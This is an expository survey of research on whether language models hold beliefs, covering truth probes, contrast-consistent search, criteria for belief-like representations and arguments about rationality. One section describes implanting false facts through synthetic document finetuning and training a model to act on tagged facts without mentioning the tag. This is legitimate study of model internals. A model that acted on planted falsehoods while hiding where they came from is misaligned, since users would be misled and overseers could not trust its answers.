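Suppose a model had only two activations, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 has a weighted sum of 2.5, so the probe outputs 0.92. A statement with activations of 0.2 and 1.9 has a weighted sum of −1.5, so the probe outputs 0.18. If we plot statements by their activations, the weights define a direction, and the probe's output rises as we move along it. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

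A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to separate true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look further, for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to write. Suppose a newspaper's fact-checker ticks each claim she thinks is true, and the printer leaves out every claim without a tick. If the printer ignored the ticks, a visitor could still use them to sort the claims, but they would not affect what the paper prints.

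### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to see whether it had found a general marker of truth. The probes did well on the unseen subjects. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

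The statements included few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
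| Negated statements, after more training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the last row, they trained new probes on the original versions of the same statements and on negated statements about the other subject. Even these probes were barely more accurate than chance.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original. It would score less than 20% on the negated scientific facts. The actual probes did better than this but worse than guessing, so "not" affected their outputs without reliably reversing them.

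Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Similarly, a program trained to recognise cows from photographs taken in fields may learn to recognise grass instead. Adding negations to the training data rules out one such feature, but many others remain, such as whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and nearly all the true ones are commonly believed.

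### Rewarding a probe for consistency

Another early method, *contrast-consistent search*, trains a probe without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), starting from the idea that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. The method uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains the probe to give the two members of each pair opposite values.

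If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two members, training reduces the sum of two penalties:

consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the outputs sum to 1. With this penalty alone, a probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the confidence penalty favors outputs near 0 and 1.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
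|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such a probe could at best reveal a model's full beliefs, not its credences. The total loss is also the same for outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 as for 0.99 and 0.01, so the method can sort answers into two groups, but researchers need some known answers to tell which group is true.

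Burns and colleagues reported over 80% accuracy on many datasets. But the penalties don't measure truth, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy them perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for a question with an even number of letters and 0 for any other question. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h incurs no penalty.

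- The consistency penalty is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence penalty is also 0.

Zero is the best possible total, so a probe for truth can't score better than this one. The proof doesn't show that training would find a probe for even numbers of letters, or that a linear probe could calculate whether the number is even. Farquhar and colleagues expected training to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations, and tested this with film reviews.

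Farquhar and colleagues gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the probes separated positive reviews from negative ones well. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The activations still differed between positive and negative reviews, but less prominently than between the two words.

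In another version, Farquhar and colleagues added an expert called Alice to the prompt and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is a more serious problem for anyone looking for beliefs. Alice's opinions are consistent, since she never thinks that a review is both positive and negative, and information about what people in a text think helps a model predict the text. A search for consistent contents can therefore find the beliefs of a person described in the text.

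When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though the penalties were close to zero. At one layer, the probe gave an average of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to sentences with one. Such a probe gives a value near 1 to both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The sun orbits the earth", even though its values for each sentence and its negation are almost perfectly consistent.

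### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for treating a representation inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like.

*Accuracy* means that the representation should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely explain it. Davidson's interpreter similarly assumes that speakers of an unknown language are mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading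 much of the internet. Accuracy is not enough, because a feature can match the labels on every available test without representing truth, as the early probes show.

*Coherence* requires the representation to obey logic or the axioms of probability, at least roughly. It should also give the same result for different wordings of the same claim, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should cover combinations of claims too, so a probe that can read the model's attitude to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author" should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein say that without this, we could not understand the model as having roughly one view of the world. A researcher can test coherence without knowing the facts, as with Ravi's beliefs about taxes. Alice's opinions and the words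 "Banana" and "Shed" show that coherence is not enough either.

*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation should work for every subject. A probe that worked for cities but not for numbers would be of little help with questions whose answers nobody knows, which is where researchers would most like to use one. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this criterion is about usefulness to us. A model might track truth differently in each subject, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. Better methods might also reveal a pattern in what now looks irregular. Uniformity without the other criteria is weak evidence of belief, since a probe that detects the word "not" works equally well in every subject.

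*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why this matters with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She forecasts accurately by reversing whatever he says. Her forecasts depend entirely on his opinions, but they are not what he believes, because he buys shares based on the opinions she reverses. Similarly, a probe might derive accurate probabilities from a model's activations even though the model doesn't act on those probabilities.

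Researchers can test whether a model uses the representation a probe has found by changing the model's activations. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts its activations so that the probe classifies "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using what the probe had found. But models also use many representations that aren't beliefs, such as representations of grammar. Changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular, for example, should make the model more likely to continue with "is" than with "are".

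The effect of changing a belief is also harder to predict than the effect of changing grammar. An honest adviser and a swindler both do better if they know the facts, but they will tell a customer different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think we need a broader understanding of what a model is doing before we can fully test for use.

### Newer tests of the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the activations that each layer passes to the next and on the outputs of individual *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

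Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard shifted the activations along the directions that the probes had found, which reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. Coherence, measured partly by testing probes on datasets they had not been trained on, was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, including a minimal form of *functionalism*, which identifies a mental state by what it does.

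Moderate coherence may be enough for belief, since people are only moderately coherent too. The measured coherence also depends on both the probe and the model. If a probe's outputs for a statement and its negation sum to 1.2 instead of 1, the extra 0.2 may come from the model's states or from the way the probe reads them.

Researchers using probes have found more orderly probabilities where they can calculate exactly what the probabilities should be. Suppose a shopkeeper is in a good or bad mood each day. You cannot see his mood, but you know how often it changes and how often he smiles in each mood. You can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that he is in a good mood after each day's smile or frown. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested ordinary language models on sequences from 40 processes of this general kind. For each sequence,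 it trained linear probes on the model's activations at 1,000 positions to predict the correct probabilities of the process's hidden states, then tested them on 4,000 other positions.

The probes predicted these probabilities better than they predicted shuffled or random ones. In processes where the hidden states carry more information than the next-symbol probabilities, the probes found more information in the activations, even though a model needs only the next-symbol probabilities to continue the sequence. The "belief state" in the title is the set of probabilities for the hidden states, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of believing something. The results show that a model's activations can contain probabilities that fit together and change with the evidence. The experiment used artificial sequences, so it does not show that a model's states about cities or medicines are equally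 orderly.

### Do a model's judgements survive a change of framing?

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested a kind of stability in sixteen models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They call their method P-StaT, short for Perturbation Stability of Truth. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, they had two kinds that are neither true nor false of the real world:

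- statements about made-up things that the models could not have read about, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"
- statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"

In one experiment, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it with the made-up statements relabelled as true, and counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true. They did the same with the fictional statements.

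In the other experiment, they asked the models whether each true statement was true, false or neither. They asked again after putting 100 made-up or fictional statements before the question, and counted the statements that a model had called true but no longer did. The table gives this count as a share of all true statements tested, across all sixteen models.

| | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
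| Probe, made-up statements relabelled | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe, fictional statements relabelled | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Question after 100 made-up statements | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Question after 100 fictional statements | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

Made-up statements caused more losses than familiar fiction in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that a model's judgements are least stable on unfamiliar material.

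The two experiments measure different things. In the probe experiment, the models' weights and activations stayed the same, and only the probe's labels changed. If activations for made-up statements lie close to those for real ones, a probe that must classify the made-up statements as true has to move its decision boundary, and some true statements end up on the wrong side. The 32.7% shows how close these activations are for word definitions, but it isn't evidence that any model gave up a belief.

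In the question experiment, the models' answers changed by more than the table suggests. At first the models called only 6,132 of about 10,000 city statements true. After the made-up statements, they no longer called 3,629 of these (59%) true. Part of this apparently serious instability about simple facts, such as which country Surat is in, may come from the longer prompt. Dies and colleagues did not test this by putting 100 ordinary true statements before the question. A model may also treat the list as a sign that the text is fiction, which would make "neither true nor false" a sensible continuation. A person who had just read 100 sentences about invented places like Norminsk might also be unsure what the next question was about.

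### Implanting a false fact

Another way to look for beliefs is to try to create one and see what follows. If Ann came to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, she would set her oven differently and expect it to wear out sooner. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant this and 23 other false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They compared three methods:

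- stating the fact persuasively in the instructions at the start of the context
- changing the weights directly, with a technique that edits what the model associates with a subject
- *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true

For the last method, they used 40,000 documents about each fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

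To test whether the fact affected related answers, Slocum and colleagues asked models for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had the fact in their instructions or had trained on the documents usually gave answers consistent with it. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

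The two more successful methods gave different results when someone challenged the model. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Models that had only read the fact in their instructions often abandoned it, whereas those trained on documents usually defended it. Letting a Qwen model trained on documents reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

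Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, both the instructions and the documents reversed the results, so that the probes classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. Coherence requires this kind of change, since a model that takes 450°F to be the standard temperature should stop representing 350°F as standard. But the probes gave similar results for models that kept the fact under pressure and models that dropped it, so they did not measure how firmly a model held to a fact.

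They then made the test harder by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and training probes specifically to detect the false ones, with 20 facts they had not implanted as a comparison. The probes detected most of the false facts and missed only the most plausible ones, which were all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

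The model may believe the fact even if probes can detect a difference. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this. A person can likewise remember that she read something in a sensational magazine and still believe it.

The methods worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used this law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. On Egan's account, we could describe the model as having two fragments, one for solving problems and one for checking texts, if that description also predicted its behavior in new tasks.

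The forum post *what happens when you train models on false facts* examines how far an implanted fact spreads inside a model by comparing probe readings from two Llama models before and after training on false documents. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probabilities of claims that follow from the false fact generally rose, and those of negations fell, for all three facts tested, but the probabilities of unrelated claims also changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the unrelated claims stayed more stable, but the effect on related claims appeared fully for only one fact and partly for the other two. Some of the smaller model's apparent inferences may have been side effects of the training, so without the unrelated claims as a check, it would have looked more coherent than it was.

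In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce a single model that accepts any fact written inside a special tag in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the tag, and then tested it on new facts. They measured how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in its answer or reasoning. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user objected, the model was less likely to keep to the fact than a model trained specifically on that fact.

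Sutradhar and Roger also translated the activations in the model's middle layers into the words they made more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag held a false fact. In the retrained model, they appeared no more strongly for a false fact than for a true one. In a later stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes the behavioural tests harder to trust, because the model had practised what the tests measure.

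The tag could give 450°F in one chat and 350°F in another. A conflict between the model's answers would then not be a conflict in its weights, as in the case of the two users who told a model different things about a shop's Sunday hours.

### Three explanations of a failed test

Suppose a probe gives "The shop is shut" a probability of 0.9 and "The shop is not shut" a probability of 0.8. The probe may misread the model, the model's states may conflict, or the model may have no belief about the shop.

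**A bad probe.** The model's states can be perfectly coherent even if the probe's outputs are not. Suppose two activations have these values:

| Sentence | Activation A | Activation B |
|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 1 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 1 |

Activation A tracks truth in every sentence. Activation B equals A in sentences without "not" and equals −A in sentences with it. If researchers train a probe only on sentences without "not", the probe may learn to add A and B, since the sum classifies all the training sentences correctly. But the sum is 0 for every sentence with "not", so this probe can't tell which of those sentences are true.

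Later research suggests that something like this went wrong with the early probes. According to Vicidomini (2026), Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that models have a representation of truth common to affirmative and negated sentences, but that describing it takes several dimensions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with better methods, a probe can reach 94% accuracy on clear truths and lies in Llama-3-8B. The failure with negation in LLaMA 30b is therefore weak evidence that the model itself was incoherent.

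The choice of probe can greatly affect the result. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two kinds of probe for predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations while it reasons. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, while a probe that learns which tokens' activations to draw on was right 88% of the time. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

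As with Othello-GPT, a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the successful probe was using information already in the activations.

**An incoherent model.** To show that the conflict is in the model, a researcher needs evidence that the model uses both of the conflicting states. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) provides part of this evidence. A probe's reading of whether a model represented its wrong answer as correct predicted whether the model would retract it, and changing the activations made retraction more or less likely. Yet these readings often conflicted with the model's answers to separate questions about the same facts. The model may therefore have had one state that guided its retractions and another that guided its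 answers to direct questions. A single state might also have changed between the two, or the model might have lacked access to what it had stored, as Lucille did with the name of the youngest von Trapp child.

A model that seems to hold contradictory beliefs about a fact may have no belief about it. If Ann has never heard of a shop, and someone makes her guess whether it is open and later whether it is shut, she may say "yes" both times without believing either. Vicidomini found that the signal for truth lies along a single direction for facts a model knows, and spreads over more directions as the model's knowledge decreases. A probe that relies on one direction should then give erratic results for obscure facts. Before calling these results contradictory beliefs, a researcher could check whether the same probe gives coherent results for facts the model clearly knows.

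If the probe fails there too, the model may have no beliefs of this kind, but another probe might still succeed. The failure of every probe would still not settle the question for an interpretationist, who looks for beliefs in what a system does. A successful probe may not be enough on its own either, since *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that evidence from inside a model must be combined with evidence from its behaviour.

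## Whether a contradiction makes a model irrational

Suppose a researcher has ruled out a bad probe and misleading questions, and a model's answers about a shop still contradict each other. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this makes the model irrational only if norms of rationality apply to it. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is *irrational*, because she violates a norm that applies to her. A toaster is *arational*, because no norm of rationality applies to it, even when it malfunctions. A library is also arational, even if its history books contradict each other.

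### Why a text predictor might have no beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues reject the quick argument that language models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something believes it. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed by, but the snow knows nothing about animals. A model might likewise carry information without knowing anything.

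They then grant that a model's states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents herself as a chef, and her imagining isn't defective just because she isn't one. If she believes she is one, her belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen. Truth is the standard for belief but not for imagination, and the argument about language models applies this standard.

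1. A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. What makes a trained model's state defective depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A model that has only been through pre-training is supposed to give the right probabilities for the next token in its training text.
4. Its states are therefore defective if they make its predictions worse, but not simply because they are false.
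5. None of its states are beliefs.

The conclusion holds even if the model has a detailed picture of the world. A simple but false picture might predict the text better than a complicated true one, and would then serve its purpose.

If a pre-trained model has no beliefs, norms about beliefs don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues add that requiring it to be consistent would work against its training. Unlike the world people learn from, text from the internet contains contradictions, so a model that predicts it well should reproduce some of them.

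This argument doesn't cover every language model. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, which makes truth part of what the model's states are for. A camera could make a model's states respond to what is in front of the camera, as our beliefs respond to what we see. Developers could choose the training text because it is true. In each case the model's states might become beliefs. A norm of consistency would then apply, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. The argument from accuracy would extend that norm to credences.

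### What it means to say that belief aims at truth

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists several interpretations of the idea that belief aims at truth. The idea may refer to an intention of the believer, a function of our cognitive processes, a norm that we should believe only what is true, or the value of believing truly.

Hofweber and colleagues infer the function of a model's states from how the model was made. That inference is less secure if truth is a norm for beliefs rather than their function. The rule that bishops move diagonally applies to anyone playing chess, but we need some other way to tell who is playing. Similarly, we might need to identify a model's beliefs by what they do before we could say that they ought to be true. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist would do this by looking at the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder, for example,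 say it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs because a single degree of belief predicts their answers.

The appeal to functions also has an odd consequence. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on true text gives a model's states the aim of truth only if the developers chose the text for its truth. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same accurate encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. The models could end up with the same weights and give the same answers, but only the first company's model would be a candidate for having beliefs. Philosophers who explain a state's content by its history already accept consequences of this kind, but anyone who thinks beliefs depend on a system's present state will see this one as a reason to reject the second premise.

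### Does predicting text favour the truth?

The linguists and computer scientists who call language models "stochastic parrots" also start from the fact that the models only predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal, and they apply this to beliefs much as Goldstein and Levinstein apply it to representations. An investor whose only goal is profit still needs beliefs about companies to achieve it. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, and accurate beliefs often do. The philosopher W. V. Quine noted that creatures that always draw the wrong conclusions from experience tend to die before reproducing.

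Hofweber and colleagues could answer that the standard for a state in a pre-trained model is how well it predicts, and that truth is only a means to that. But the same reasoning seems to imply that truth isn't the standard for human beliefs either, since natural selection preserved our brains for their effect on reproduction. One reply is that a part can have its own function that serves a larger one. Hearts help animals reproduce by pumping blood, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective even in an animal that will never have young. Some cells in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges, according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), and one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. If training can give a model's state the function of representing whether a shop is open, then the state is defective when it is wrong about the shop, even though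 training rewarded only prediction.

Some biologists and philosophers have modelled circumstances in which a creature benefits from misperceiving the rewards of a choice, or does better without forming beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that every goal favours true beliefs, and they conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

An experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) bears on how strongly text prediction favours the truth. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that simply matched these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability.

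Krestnikov compared the probability a model assigns to the correct solution with the total probability it assigns to all possible errors. Comparing the correct solution with a single error could be misleading. For example, if a model assigns 50% to the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible errors, the correct solution is ten times as likely as any one error, but the model is no more likely to be right than wrong.

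In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59% of the probability when the errors were random, and 49% when they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast, with about 55% to 57% for random errors and 50% for a single rule. In a different test, the truth had a slight advantage over one false rule, so models may be less likely to adopt some false rules than others.

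These models slightly favoured the truth over unpredictable errors, but usually not over errors that followed a pattern. This fits Hofweber and colleagues' view that a false state can work perfectly well for predicting text. But it doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs. A child who hears the same falsehood from half of her teachers may come to believe it, and her belief is still defective. Krestnikov also makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

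### When the raters are wrong

Fine-tuning for truthfulness has a similar problem, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If a rater wrongly thinks that a shop is closed on Sundays, she will mark down the correct answer that it is open. The model's states may then acquire the function of matching the raters' opinions.

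The raters' opinions may not even be consistent. If Ann, Bo and Cleo were the raters and the majority decided each reward, they would reward the model for three answers about the shop that cannot all be true.

Human teaching has the same weakness, but we don't conclude that pupils have no beliefs. A teacher who is wrong about whether the shop opens on Sundays will praise a pupil for agreeing with her, but the pupil can go there on a Sunday and find out. Some training gives a model a comparable check. If developers reward a model for forecasting events accurately, the reward depends on what happens rather than on what a rater thinks. Hofweber and colleagues compare the worry about raters to the old worry that perception may connect us only to how things appear. They leave open exactly what would make truth the standard for a state.

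### Two demands on one model

Most chatbots are pre-trained and then fine-tuned for truthfulness. According to Hofweber and colleagues, this puts them under conflicting norms, because pre-training requires a model to match a body of text that contradicts itself, while fine-tuning requires it to be consistent. A model that contradicts itself about the date of a battle may have failed to be rational, or it may be accurately reproducing a contradiction in its training text.

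If a norm of consistency applies to the model, its contradictory beliefs violate that norm even when a conflict caused them. Similarly, someone who promises to be in two places at noon can keep one promise only by breaking the other, but she still breaks it. The conflict does make the contradiction hard to interpret. A researcher can't tell from the model's contradictions alone whether the norm influences it, because pre-training would produce some of them whether or not it does.

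Hofweber and colleagues propose controlling the training text. If a model learned only from consistent text, nobody could attribute the model's contradictions to the text. If the text were slightly inconsistent, any further inconsistency in the model might measure how irrational it was. This is not possible with ordinary models, because their training text is vast and too hard to check for consistency, so the researchers need an artificial body of text.

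### A model trained on a controlled world

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built such a text from 100,000 facts based on Wikidata, an online database. For each fact they wrote ten short sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". At least six of the ten had the same answer, and the rest could have different ones. They also wrote sentences saying that such statements were true or false, and sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

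In this artificial world, some facts made others more likely. For instance, where people studied affected what jobs they were likely to have. Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on the text. They also gave the text to a program that used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each fact was. These were the probabilities an ideal believer would assign given the same evidence as the model.

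The model memorised more than 90% of the facts, but its probabilities differed from the ideal believer's by about 0.24 on average and broke the rules of probability. The table gives the size of these violations before and after Hase and colleagues changed one fact in the model; for a coherent model, they would be zero.

| Sentences tested | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| With "is true" or "is false" | 0.40 | 0.52 |
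| With "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| With "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| With "or" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

To change a fact, researchers fine-tuned the model briefly on a new sentence, in one case about where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal believer then changed its estimate of her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model accepted the new place of study, but not the new occupation or the sentence saying that the new statement "is true".

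This was typical. When a change to one fact should have altered the answer about a second, the model always gave the new answer about the first but gave the right answer about the second only 1% of the time. Before the change, it had answered correctly about these second facts 97% of the time. Its answers about other people stayed almost the same.

Hofweber and colleagues interpret the experiment more favourably in their paper. They say that the model's probabilities appear to follow the degree of inconsistency in the training text, and that this largely supports the view that rational norms have an influence. This is hard to reconcile with the violations in the table. Pre-training also rewards a model for giving an answer a probability of 0.6 when six sentences in ten contain it, so no rational norm is needed to explain that behaviour.

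The experiment also doesn't separate the two demands. Hase and colleagues only pre-trained their models, on text they had deliberately made inconsistent. On Hofweber and colleagues' own account, a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, and no norm of coherence applies to it. A proper test would train models on more and less consistent text, fine-tune them all for truthfulness, and compare how often they contradicted themselves.

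The model's sentences also may not have meant what they appear to mean. Hase and colleagues say that it memorised the sentences with "not", "and" and "or" but apparently did not learn what these words mean. If so, its probability for a sentence with "not" may not be a credence in the negation of anything. Similarly, in the database where ¬ only marked the lines that a clerk had typed, two lines that look contradictory may not be.

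### Who failed to update?

Someone who learned where Grace Stone Coates had studied and never reconsidered her occupation would be reasoning badly. It is less clear that the model reasoned badly. Hofweber and colleagues regard a change to a model's weights as an outside intervention rather than the model's response to evidence. But if the model has beliefs, they should still be coherent after the change.

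Hase and colleagues give several possible reasons for such failures. The editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be reproducing its training text instead of trying to be consistent. Next-word training gives a model little practice in revising old beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not draw on any ability it has to revise them. Some evidence suggests that the method matters. When Slocum and colleagues trained a much larger model on thousands of documents about one false fact, its answers to related questions usually changed too.

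If the model simulates the people who wrote its text, it is unclear whose belief a researcher has changed. Hase and colleagues say that if the model is more like a database, its developers are responsible for its inconsistencies.

A model may do better when the new information is in its prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested this with models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker's favourite author may be Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker then mentions a preference for reading social observers. The experimenters asked how much more probable the model found this remark from a fan of Austen than from a fan of Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule,

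new odds = old odds × P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)

They compared the change in each model's probabilities with the change this formula required. The correlation rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model, but all the models changed their probabilities too little. If the remark was four times as likely from a fan of Austen, for example, the odds should have quadrupled, but in the largest Qwen model they would typically have about doubled.

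These models, too, had only been pre-trained. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, none of them had beliefs, yet the larger ones came closer to revising their probabilities as a rational believer would. Coming closer to a norm therefore doesn't show that the norm applies, just as a planet whose path fits an equation exactly isn't obliged to follow it.

### Thinking without reasoning

Another argument for arationality concerns how a model moves from one state to the next. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models don't think, because if they did, they would be both rational and not rational. They call a thinker rational if its conclusions mostly follow from its premises or are supported by them. They think a model would fail this test because its premises would be about patterns of words, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world.

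Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the claim that a thinker must be rational. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Since making an inference is a way of thinking, an irrational model would still be a thinker. Davidson would disagree in the case of a creature whose inferences were nearly all bad, because an interpreter would have no reason to attribute the premises and conclusions of those inferences to it.

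Gottlieb and colleagues think that models, if they think at all, are probably arational thinkers. Their minds would work only by *association*, in which one thought brings up another without being a reason for it. If you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then get sick, its smell may make you feel sick for years, even if you learn that someone had poisoned that particular helping. By contrast, Ann stopped believing that the shop was shut when her neighbour told her that the sign was a mistake.

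A transition between thoughts is probably associative if reasons cannot change it and only two kinds of conditioning, extinction and counterconditioning, can. In *extinction*, a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell stops doing so after hearing it many times without getting food. In *counterconditioning*, an animal's response to something changes because it learns to connect that thing with a reward or punishment. Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to four ways of changing what a model does.

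- **More pre-training.** Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After enough ordinary text, it stops following "sleep" with "furiously". They regard this as extinction.
- **Fine-tuning with human ratings.** If raters give low scores to "That's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. They regard this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing the temperature.** This affects all the model's answers at once, so it reveals little about any particular transition, much as stimulating a brain with electrodes would.
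- **Chatting.** A user can give a model a reason to change its answer, and it may change it. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the model thereby responds to the reason. To act for a reason, one has to believe it, and they hold that a model's beliefs depend on its weights, which stay the same during a chat.

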